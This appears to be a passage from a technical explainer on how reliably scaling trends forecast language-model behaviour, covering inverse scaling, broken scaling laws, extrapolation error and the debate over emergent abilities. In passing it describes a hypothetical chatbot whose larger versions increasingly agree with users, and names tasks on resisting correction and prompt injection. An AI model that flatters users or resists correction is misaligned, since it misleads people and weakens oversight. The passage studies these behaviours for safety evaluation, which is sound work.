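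### GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect

The best-known reversal came in March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 100% on the Hindsight Neglect task. Accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, with no sign of a coming rise. OpenAI reported this result alongside its successful forecasts of loss and coding scores.

Scale may not have caused the jump. McKenzie and colleagues doubted whether GPT-4 belonged to the same series as the earlier models, and they did not know whether the version OpenAI tested had been further trained on human feedback. The result therefore shows that the trend failed to predict the next model, which is what matters for forecasting, but it does not show that scale alone would have reversed the trend.

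GPT-4 reversed only some of the inverse scaling trends. McKenzie and colleagues received separate GPT-4 results on five prize tasks. The model did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra, had mixed results on Pattern Match Suppression, and scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. An evaluator who expected recovery on Memo Trap because GPT-4 had recovered on Hindsight Neglect would have been wrong.

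### Why a decline can come before a recovery

Wei and colleagues suggest that distractor tasks explain the U-shape. Small models can do neither the distractor task nor the true one, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do the distractor task, which leads them to the wrong answer. Large models can do the true task and ignore the distractor. The researchers call this hypothesis speculative and did not test it directly.

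Some simple arithmetic shows how it would work. Take a question with two options. Let t be the chance that a model can do the true task, and d the chance that it can do the distractor task. If it can do the true task, it answers correctly. If it can do only the distractor task, it answers wrongly, and if it can do neither, it guesses and is right half the time. Then

accuracy = t + (1 − t)(1 − d)/2

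The values below are invented, for five models of increasing size.

| Model | d | t | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Second | 0.6 | 0 | 20% |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 14.5% |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Largest | 1 | 0.95 | 95% |

Neither ability gets worse, yet accuracy falls by more than two thirds before it recovers. An evaluator who tested only the first three models would see a steady decline. A straight line fitted to those three scores drops below zero by the fourth model, which gets half the questions right.

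Between two models of similar size, accuracy rises if (1 + d) times the gain in the true ability, t, exceeds (1 − t) times the gain in the distracting ability, d. Early on, t has to grow as fast as d to keep the score level, but by the third model it needs to grow only about half as fast. Because d can't exceed 1, it eventually stops pulling the score down. The formula doesn't guarantee that t rises, though, and if it never does, the score stays near zero.

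The accuracy score also doesn't show how much of the true task a model has learned. The third model gets 14.5% with d = 0.9 and t = 0.1, but a model with d = 0.71 and t = 0 would get the same score without having begun to learn the true task. To tell them apart, evaluators would need another measurement, such as accuracy on the same NeQA questions without the "not". Wei and colleagues caution that even this would be imperfect, because the two abilities may interact when one question involves both tasks.

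A model that merely lacks an ability should score about 50% on a balanced two-option test. If a model scores well below that, it is systematically choosing the wrong answer, so it has picked up something about the question. This makes a recovery more plausible, but the score can't be used to predict when it might come.

The formula fits some prize tasks better than others. On Hindsight Neglect, PaLM's accuracy started near 50%, fell to 20% and rose to 88%, roughly as the formula predicts. But on Resisting Correction, the smallest PaLM model scored 93%, so it was not guessing. McKenzie and colleagues find it plausible that performance will later recover on tasks with distractors or misleading examples, but consider recovery harder to predict when the decline comes from a strong prior or unwanted imitation. A U-shape can also arise without a distractor, when accuracy on a test's easy and hard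 questions moves in opposite directions.

In the chatbot case, agreeing with the user may be the distractor task, and checking the claim may be the true task. If larger models are learning to please users faster than they are learning to check claims, the rate of agreement could keep rising for a while and then fall. The four measured rates can't rule this out.

### The prize tasks on later models

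Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, retested nine of the eleven tasks with three reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini). All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. Memo Trap remained somewhat difficult, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on it with extended reasoning than without.

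The researchers varied how long each model reasoned rather than how large it was, so this was not a repeat of the original experiment. With longer reasoning, scores on the prize tasks mostly stayed flat or improved, although the paper also introduces new tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. The high scores show that some of the old declines did not persist into later models, but they do not show which change ended them, because larger models, further training and step-by-step reasoning all arrived between 2022 and 2025. The contest's questions are also public, so later models may have seen them in training.

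### How common irregular trends are

Estimating how often trends reverse requires tasks that weren't selected for showing reversals. Inverse scaling looks uncommon in collections of such tasks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) cites a count of 12 inverse tasks among the 204 in BIG-Bench, and in its own analysis of standard benchmarks, 7.7% of individual problems showed inverse scaling. The paper attributes this to overthinking caused by the prompt rather than to a limit on what large models can do.

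*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compares smaller and larger open-weight models that take both images and text. The smaller model won in a minority of the comparisons, mainly on visual perception, spatial reasoning across several images, and certain science and mathematics subtasks. The researchers retested 375 such cases with step-by-step reasoning. The larger model then won in 101 of them, but the smaller model kept a clear advantage in 96, so prompting explains at most part of the effect.

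Trends can be irregular without being inverse, and irregular trends of all kinds turn out to be much more common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed results from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. The earlier team had trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text. It related a model's error rate on downstream tasks to its loss L on a validation text, one kept out of training:

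Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from the fit. If the relation holds, the error rate is a straight line when plotted against exp(−γL) instead of L. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a line after a transformation of this kind. They plotted each of the 46 tasks separately and found that 18 (39%) were predictable.

The other 28 tasks fell into five groups. On inverse tasks, scores got worse as loss fell, and on nonmonotonic tasks, scores changed direction. Scores on noisy tasks improved but with large scatter, while scores on trendless tasks showed no clear relation to loss. On breakthrough tasks, scores stayed low and then rose steeply in an S-shaped curve.

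Lourie and colleagues got the 39% figure by checking whether a curve fitted the models already measured, not by making forecasts and counting the misses. Their paper gives no numerical threshold for a close fit, so another team might sort some tasks differently. Only the inverse and nonmonotonic groups show trends that run in the wrong direction or turn. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, so some trendless tasks may have been too hard for every model in the study. The finding still matters to anyone planning to extrapolate a single score, because most tasks in this ordinary collection lacked a usable trend line.

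### How the choice of data and set-up changes a trend

Lourie and colleagues also found that a trend can depend on which validation text is used to measure loss. To compare models trained on different collections, researchers measure every model's loss on the same text. The options included C4, a large collection of web pages, and a set of code in 100 programming languages.

On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the choice of validation text reversed the result. When loss was measured on C4, models trained on the RedPajama collection appeared to improve sooner than models trained on C4, but when loss was measured on code, the C4 models appeared to improve sooner. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both plots, and only the loss values differed. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 and separate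 curves when it was measured on code. A developer using such curves to choose training data could reach opposite decisions depending on the validation text, and there is no settled way to choose that text.

As a further check, Lourie and colleagues used a second set of experiments, by Ian Magnusson and colleagues, which shared ten tasks with the first. They evaluated 200 saved models from the second set, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured loss on C4 for both sets. The two sets used different architectures, prompts and numbers of worked examples, as well as different numbers of answer choices on CommonsenseQA, a common-sense test.

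CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the first set and followed a clean line in the second. MMLU scores rose in both sets, but the shape of the trend and the amount of scatter were very different. BoolQ, the yes-or-no test, showed a visible trend in the first set but none in the second, because the second set covered too narrow a range of loss for the trend to appear. Lourie and colleagues conclude that investigators must verify a scaling law in their own setting before relying on it.

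### What defenders of extrapolation can answer

Gadre and colleagues had reached a far more favourable conclusion from the same models. They fitted their curve to small models and predicted the average error rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute needed to train it. They acknowledged that individual tasks can be hard to predict. The findings of the two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, since Gadre and colleagues predicted an average across tasks, while the other paper covers tasks individually.

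That average covered 17 of the 46 tasks. Gadre and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored 10 points or more above chance. Defenders can reasonably say that evaluators can apply this rule before the large model exists, because it needs only small models. The rule removes tasks that are still too hard to show any trend, but it would not remove every task whose trend later reverses. Small models did very well on Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens, so evaluators could keep both tasks under this rule and then be misled by them.

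Defenders can also reply that much of the irregularity comes from changing several things at once. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes evidence that pretraining loss corresponds to capability as long as the training data stays the same, even when model size and architecture change. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute under controlled conditions, and that researchers have used clustering to identify tasks that scale predictably. Lourie and colleagues call scaling laws unreliable under current practice, but they expect that better methods may overcome some of the difficulties.

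Like the GPT-4 forecasts, this reply helps a developer who controls the training more than it helps an outside evaluator. Reversals also occurred on PaLM even with fixed data. Its three larger models all trained on 780 billion tokens under the same procedure, yet Sig Figs accuracy fell from 38% to 27% before rising to 60%.

One could also defend extrapolation by pointing out that most of the reversals were improvements. On Hindsight Neglect, someone who ignored the task's own trend and assumed that larger models generally do better would have forecast GPT-4's score more accurately than someone who extended the line. But this supports relying on general progress rather than on the task's own trend, and that trend is often all evaluators have for a dangerous behaviour. Memo Trap and Prompt Injection are also a reason not to assume that the general tendency will override a task's trend by the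 next model.

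## The case for predicting only a short way beyond the data

OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's coding performance, but GPT-4 also reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect, so it can't be a general rule that trends hold or that they break. A middle view is that a fitted trend is good evidence close to the data and becomes weaker evidence further away. In the chatbot case, where the largest tested model has 30 billion parameters, the trend would support a forecast for a model with 60 billion, a much weaker forecast for 300 billion, and hardly any forecast for 3 trillion.

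Part of the loss comes from measurement noise, and statisticians have an exact formula for that part. A larger part comes from choosing the wrong curve, which the formula doesn't cover.

### How noise turns into forecast error

The simplest case is a straight line fitted by least squares to n points. Let x be the logarithm of compute and y the logarithm of the score, so that the line represents a power law. The fitted line always passes through the point of averages (x̄, ȳ), and the forecast at a new point x₀ is

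ŷ(x₀) = ȳ + b(x₀ − x̄)

where b is the fitted slope. Noise affects both ȳ and b. If the measurements scatter independently around the line with standard deviation s, the average has variance s²/n and the slope has variance s²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the tested x-values from x̄. The forecast multiplies any error in the slope by the distance x₀ − x̄. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

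standard error = s·√(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

Suppose a developer makes five training runs, at 10^18, 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 operations, and the scatter is 0.02 in base-10 logarithms, or about 5% of the score. Then x̄ is 20 and Sxx is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10.

| Compute of the new model | Multiple of the largest run | Standard error in log units | As a share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1 | 0.015 | 4% |
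| 10^24 | 100 | 0.027 | 6% |
| 10^26 | 10,000 | 0.039 | 9% |

The error grows by a factor of only about two and a half over four orders of magnitude. Five runs also give a poor estimate of s, and with that uncertainty included, a 95% range at 10^26 would run from about 25% below the forecast to 33% above it. Many decisions could still be made with a range that wide, so noise of this size is a weak argument for keeping forecasts short.

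*Small-Scale Experiments* shows how much each run contributes to the forecast, which is a weighted sum of the measured values. The weight of run j is 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)(x_j − x̄)/Sxx. For the forecast at 10^26, the weights from the smallest run to the largest are −1.0, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4. If the largest run's value is too high, the forecast is too high by 1.4 times the error. If the smallest run's value is too high, the forecast is too low by the size of that run's error. An error in the middle run changes the forecast by only 0.2 times its size.

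Developers should therefore spread their runs out. If all five runs were spaced evenly between 10^21 and 10^22, the standard error at 10^26 would be 0.114, almost three times as large, even though the average run would be closer to the target.

All these figures hold only if the true trend is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Zhao and Ren draw a similar widening band around a loss forecast and state the same condition, adding that the band also assumes the irreducible loss is known. Estimating the irreducible loss from the data adds uncertainty that is correlated with the uncertainty in the slope. Many published forecasts have no band. According to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), most existing methods for fitting scaling laws give a single estimate.

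### Why small runs can't settle the floor

*Small-Scale Experiments* also tested the limits of extrapolation on real models. The researchers trained language models at seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters. They fitted a loss law of the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' to the four sizes up to 34 million and used the three larger sizes to check it. At each size, they trained many models with randomly drawn settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, and used the best results. The main experiment tried more than 800 settings at each of the four small sizes and 64 at the largest.

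The search for good settings mattered more than any other choice. No scaling law was visible with 4 settings per model size, and the fit became accurate only with 256. Small models are the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A search that is too short will therefore tend to overstate the loss of the smallest models most. Because the smallest runs have negative weights in the forecast, overstating their loss makes the prediction for a large model too optimistic.

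With the full search, the law's typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.004 bits per character, no worse than at 134 million. The largest model had eight times as many parameters as the largest one in the fit, which the researchers describe as success across an order of magnitude. They also increased the training data in proportion to model size, so the same step was about sixtyfold in compute.

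They then fitted the law several times, each time to a separate sample of 128 runs, to see how the forecasts behaved further out. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it, because their estimates of the irreducible loss differed widely. In small models, the parts of the loss that depend on size and data are large, so a slightly different slope can make up for a very different irreducible loss. As a model grows, those parts shrink, and the forecast depends almost entirely on the irreducible loss.

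Two invented curves show the effect: 2.0 + 2.0·x^(−0.2) and 1.5 + 2.5·x^(−0.143), where x is compute relative to the smallest run.

| Compute relative to the smallest run | Loss with a floor of 2.0 | Loss with a floor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 3.30 |
| 100 (largest run) | 2.80 | 2.79 |
| 10,000 | 2.32 | 2.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.13 | 1.85 |

Within the tested range, from 1 to 100, the curves differ by at most about 1%. At 10,000 times the largest run, they differ by about 14%. More data from the tested range would help distinguish them only if the noise were well below 1%.

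Uncertainty about the floor can change a decision. The researchers compared two designs for the transformer, the standard architecture of language models. The layers that rescale the model's internal values come before each processing step in the pre-norm design and after it in the post-norm design. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm somewhere beyond the tested sizes when each design had its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they shared one.

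The researchers chose pre-norm, which is also today's usual practice, mainly because it did better in the results near the data and post-norm was harder to tune. They advise using small experiments to understand how a design behaves, not to pick the one with the lowest extrapolated loss. Their conclusion is more hopeful than the one two of the four, Lourie and Cho, had reached about downstream tasks, but it concerns only training loss with fixed data.

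### When two different curves fit the same data

In the floor example, both curves at least had the same form. The errors are much larger when evaluators choose the wrong form, as with an exponential and a logistic curve that share the same early growth. Measure time from the logistic curve's midpoint, in units chosen so that k = 1, and express both curves as multiples of the ceiling K:

exponential: e^t  logistic: 1/(1 + e^(−t))

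The ratio of the first to the second is exactly 1 + e^t.

| Time | Exponential | Logistic | Exponential divided by logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 1.007 |
| −3 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 1.05 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 1.37 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 8.4 |

Five units before the midpoint, the exponential and logistic curves agree within 1%. Three units before it, they differ by 5%, and with 5% scatter in the scores, a single measurement could not distinguish them. A doubling takes about 0.7 units, so this point is a little over four doublings before the midpoint. At the midpoint, the exponential has reached the ceiling while the logistic curve is only halfway there. Two units later, the exponential is more than seven times the ceiling.

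Early data show little sign of a coming plateau because a logistic curve's relative growth rate falls only in proportion to the share of its ceiling it has reached. That rate is k(1 − y/K), where y is the current value and K is the ceiling, so at 5% of the ceiling the curve grows 5% more slowly than an exponential with rate k.

The standard error formula assumes a straight line, so it does not account for a bend in the trend after the last measurement. Suppose the true trend is logistic and an evaluator measures it without noise at times −7, −6, −5, −4 and −3. A straight line through the logarithms of these values fits within about 1%. At time 2, the line forecasts 6.7 times the ceiling, with a standard error of just over 2%. The true value is 0.88 times the ceiling.

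A success rate can't exceed 100%, so an exponential fit must fail once it predicts more than that. But this limit doesn't help predict whether the curve will level off earlier, for example at 30%, or how a quantity with no obvious maximum will behave.

### Scaling laws with breaks

One response is to use a more flexible curve. A simple power law can't describe a reversal, since its slope has the same sign everywhere. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve made of several power laws joined smoothly end to end, a form that astrophysicists already used:

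y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

The symbol ∏ᵢ means multiplying together one bracket for each break, from i = 1 to n. The score is y, the quantity that increases is x, and the limiting value is a. The constant b sets the height, and c₀ sets the slope of the first segment. Each break has a position dᵢ, a change in slope cᵢ and a constant fᵢ that controls its sharpness, with smaller values giving sharper breaks.

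With a single break, the bracket is close to 1 far below d₁ because x/d₁ is tiny, so y − a follows b·x^(−c₀). Far above d₁, the 1 in the bracket is negligible, so the bracket contributes a factor of (x/d₁)^(−c₁) and the exponent of x becomes −(c₀ + c₁). If y is an error rate with c₀ = 0.2 and c₁ = −0.5, the exponent changes from −0.2 to +0.3. A tenfold increase in scale then cuts the error by about 37% before the break and doubles it afterward. A second break can turn the curve down again, so the formula can describe double descent, in which a model's test error falls, rises and falls again as the model gets larger.

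Caballero and colleagues compared their curve with four simpler ones on data they held out at larger scales. Their curve extrapolated most accurately on 69% of 72 image-classification tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the best of the simpler curves. This suggests that many real trends bend in ways that a plain power law misses, although the most accurate of the five forecasts could still be far off.

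With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit to past scores is little evidence that it is right. A formula with one break has six constants, and the evaluators in the chatbot case have only four scores, so they could not estimate even one break without fixing some of the constants in advance.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several quantities that change together, such as parameters, data and training steps. A break in the trend for one quantity can then depend on the others. For example, the trend may break at a different model size when there is more training data. This could be one reason why performance on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks changed direction at different amounts of compute for different model families, though the paper doesn't test that.

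The 2026 formula gave the best extrapolation on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On the loss data from Hoffmann and colleagues, its typical error was about 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the simpler form of law they had used. For many purposes, an error of 1.7% would have been good enough.

The later paper also describes reversals differently. Caballero and colleagues observe that they always seem to come from the sum of a falling and a rising power law:

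y = b·x^(−c) + g·x^h

With b = 1, g = 0.001 and c = h = 0.3, the falling part dominates at first, the two parts become equal at x = 100,000, and the total rises from there on. At x = 1,000, a hundredth of the way to the turn, the rising part already makes up 6% of the total, so very precise measurements could show the curve flattening well before it turns. But a falling curve also flattens as it nears its floor, and evaluators could easily mistake one for the other. Even without a turn, a single power law fitted to a sum of several can be biased.

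The evidence for this gradual reversal comes mainly from overfitting, when a model learns its training examples too closely, and from settings such as too high a learning rate. It does not settle whether harmful behaviour in large models also reverses gradually.

### Why data before a break can't locate it

A formula that allows for breaks still needs data to show where they are. The error rate above has an exponent that changes from −0.2 to +0.3 and a limiting value of zero. The table shows how far the error lies above the original power law when the break is smooth (f = 1) and when it is sharp (f = 0.25).

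| Scale relative to the break | Smooth break | Sharp break |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5% | 0.001% |
| One half | 22% | 0.8% |
| At the break | 41% | 9% |
| Ten times | 232% | 216% |

Suppose the largest tested model is at half the scale at which a sharp break occurs. Its error would differ from the original power law by 0.8%, too little to distinguish from ordinary noise. Curves with a break at twice the tested scale, a break at twenty times that scale, or no break would all fit the data about equally well. Yet at ten times the break's scale, the error would be more than three times what the original power law predicts.

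In 2022, Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers and found that the trend changed to a much steeper power law at about 415 training examples. Their curve accurately predicted the results for larger training sets, but only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Each point was the average of more than 1,000 runs, so the measurements were far more precise than most evaluators could obtain. They concluded that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sharp break well beyond the data.

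The 2026 paper shows that noise isn't the only cause of this problem. The researchers trained a small network to decide whether the number of ones in four hidden positions of a 40-digit binary string was odd or even. The loss doesn't visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps, but the unified formula predicted the later results well from suitable data. The researchers then simulated the fitted curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, and tried to recover it from a limited range. They still needed data close enough to each break to predict what came after it, so repeating small-scale runs can't replace measuring nearer the break.

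### Objections from both sides

Defenders of long extrapolation object that forecasts limited to short steps may come too late to inform a decision. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding scores from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. If it had trusted only tenfold steps, it would have had to train a model with a tenth of GPT-4's compute before making a forecast. In the chatbot case, a 100-billion-parameter model trained on proportionally less data would take about a ninth of the compute of the 300-billion one. Testing it would reduce the last step from a tenfold increase in size to a threefold one, but the developer would have to pay for the extra run and might already have settled its security plans by the time the results arrived.

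An imprecise distant forecast can also be useful. The three curves fitted to the chatbot scores gave 28%, 46% and 59%. If the developer would add a safeguard at any rate above 25%, all three forecasts lead to the same decision. If the threshold is 45%, the 28% forecast leads to a different decision from the other two, and a test on a nearer model is much more useful.

Some long forecasts also succeed. Wu and Wei's law for safety probes stayed accurate at 24 times the largest fitted size, and Caballero and colleagues' 2022 paper reports an accurate extrapolation to more than 100,000 times the largest fitted scale. Distance itself may therefore do less harm than the middle view implies. An unseen change in the trend ruins a forecast, and a longer extrapolation is more likely to include one.

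A rough calculation shows how much a shorter extrapolation might help. Suppose breaks in a trend occur at random along the logarithmic axis, averaging one per four orders of magnitude. The chance of at least one break is 22% over the next order of magnitude and 63% over the next four. This rate is invented, and a real one can't be estimated from the counts of inverse and irregular tasks because they don't record how often trends turn per order of magnitude.

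Researchers who distrust trends can reply that 22% is a large risk for a dangerous behaviour, and that a trend can break just past the last tested model. PaLM's performance on Modus Tollens collapsed over less than a tenfold increase in model size, and the trend on Hindsight Neglect failed at the next model. Predicting only a short way beyond the data makes such surprises less likely but doesn't limit how large they can be.

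The best argument for forecasting only a short way ahead is that evaluators discover a failed forecast sooner, if they retest at set intervals. A developer that finds a break in the trend at 100 billion parameters can still change its plans for a 300-billion-parameter model. But this helps only if the developer tests the smaller model before releasing it or giving it access to sensitive systems.

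## Whether sudden changes lie in the model or in the score

A trend can break because the model has changed or because of how evaluators score its answers. If the scoring is the cause, evaluators may be able to compute a smoother score from the same answers and extrapolate its trend instead.

The dispute began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected dozens of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had, and called them emergent. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, at 13 billion parameters, and then did clearly better than chance. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10^23 operations. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no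 better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture was the cause, but PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested.

Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. They didn't claim that each ability requires a model of a fixed size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance, although larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not.

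### How a strict score creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^10.

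| Per-token accuracy | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Per-token accuracy rises most at the first step, from 0.50 to 0.80, but the exact-match score stays near zero. The exact-match score rises most at the next step, when per-token accuracy rises by only half as much as before. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily.

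Schaeffer and colleagues derived the same effect from the scaling law for loss. If the loss per token is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, the chance of getting all L tokens right is

exact match = exp(−L·(N/c)^α)

The loss follows a smooth power law, yet the score stays near zero and then climbs, and the rise comes later for longer answers.

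Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with an exact-match rate of 0.001 has about an 82% chance of getting nothing right on a 200-question test. Evaluators would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

The researchers tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict score but added many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities an earlier researcher had labelled by hand in BIG-Bench appeared under two scores, exact match and one that gave a point only if the right option had the highest probability. In image-recognition models, they produced sudden jumps by giving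 credit only when a model classified several images in a row correctly.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They warned that exact matching could hide gradual gains, and on six emergent tasks they found that loss improved even among models that scored near chance. They still thought the explanation was incomplete, because scores also jumped on classification tasks and because the loss did not show at what model size a jump would occur.

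Schaeffer put the case more strongly in public than in the paper. He told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages and explicitly leaves open whether language models can have emergent abilities.

The formula also has limits as a forecasting tool. It assumes that errors in different tokens are independent, which the researchers acknowledge is rarely true. If a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 got either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, its exact-match score would be 0.80, not the 0.11 the formula gives. The formula also magnifies small forecast errors. If a per-token accuracy forecast of 0.95 is off by up to 0.02 either way, the exact-match score could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.74. A smoother score makes the trend easier to see, but evaluators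 who need the strict score still have to convert the forecast.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Later researchers found jumps that smoother scores did not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models at intermediate points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Besides accuracy, they measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. All three measures stayed flat until training loss fell below a certain level, after which they improved.

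They therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts. An ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This handles cases such as Gopher and Chinchilla, which used similar compute but reached different losses. It could also help with forecasting, because developers can predict loss fairly well. But they learn the critical loss only when some model passes it, so they can't use the definition to predict the first jump.

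Two papers on individual training runs also suggest that sudden changes can occur in the model itself. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained to add numbers from different random starting points. Its score is the largest loss on any single token of the answer. As with exact match, one bad token is enough to ruin the score, but there is no cut-off between right and wrong. The models still formed two clusters, so an evaluator who trains only one model at each size could mistake a lucky run for an effect of size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, both during training and across model sizes. It also reports that altering a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, could make abilities appear early. This is stronger evidence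 of a change inside the model than the shape of a curve, because it tests the suspected mechanism directly.

These findings are compatible with smooth scaling laws, because many abrupt gains at different points can add up to a smooth loss curve. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that no dangerous ability will appear suddenly.

Critics also question how Schaeffer and colleagues screened BIG-Bench for jumps. Their emergence score divides the difference between the best and worst results by the median step between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The median step is 10 points, so the emergence score is 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the cut-off, although most people would call the step from 20% to 90% a jump. The survey also describes some tasks as discontinuous whatever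 the score, including modular arithmetic and recalling the periodic table.

On multiple-choice tests, accuracy depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one, so even a perfect forecast of the right option's probability isn't enough to predict accuracy. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* suggests that it may be possible to fit scaling laws to the wrong options' probabilities too.

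*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps, and that it remains unclear which jumps reflect a change in the model's mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists under a continuous score, within groups of equally difficult questions, with different prompts, and without worked examples in the prompt. It also recommends looking for internal measures that change before the jump.

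### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Grouping questions by difficulty can reveal changes that a flat average hides. Wu and Lo, in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), did this with 56 models and six multiple-choice tasks on which performance stagnates and then rises sharply. For each question, they calculated q, the probability a model gives the correct option divided by the total probability it gives all the listed options. Their score is the average of −(1 − q)², so 0 is perfect, −1 is the worst possible, and giving four options equal probability scores about −0.56.

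They called the compute at which accuracy starts to rise sharply the emergence threshold and located it by eye. They then sorted the questions by the average score of all models below the threshold. On the easiest questions, performance followed an inverted U and then improved steadily. On the hardest, it followed a U. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average looked flat. The average began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easy questions began to improve again.

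Two MMLU questions show the pattern in three Pythia models, which were trained on the same data in the same order. The figures are the probabilities each model assigned to the right answer.

| Question and right answer | Group | 70 million | 160 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is made from cacao seeds? (chocolate) | Easiest | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| How many of 35 problems can you miss and still score 80%? (7) | Hardest | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

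For the hard questions, Wu and Lo suggest the distractor explanation that other researchers proposed for the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. One MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't flow from", and models with little training compute gave the lowest average probability, 0.18, to the right answer and 0.29 to an option that would be right without the "doesn't". For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest double descent.

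The sorting itself may produce part of the pattern. Suppose the smallest models guess evenly and somewhat larger ones share an arbitrary bias, such as a bias toward option A. Questions where the bias happens to match the right answer will land in the easy group and performance on them will appear to improve, while the rest will land in the hard group and appear to get worse. One question in the easiest group is about the share of Americans who supported the Social Security Act in 1935, which is not common knowledge. The right answer was option A, at 90%, and small models' average probabilities declined from A to D. Some questions may therefore be classed as easy because small models made lucky guesses.

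The evidence also varies between tasks. An appendix describes the pattern in reverse for two of the six tasks, contradicting the main text. Three tasks without a sudden rise did not show the pattern at all, which fits the explanation but also means that evaluators can't assume a new task will show it. On MMLU and arithmetic, the average rose sharply past the threshold even under the continuous score.

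### Forecasting the rise from smaller models

Wu and Lo used the pattern to forecast the rise from models below the threshold. Their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, works as follows:

1. Take only the models below the emergence threshold and sort the questions into easy, medium and hard groups by those models' scores.
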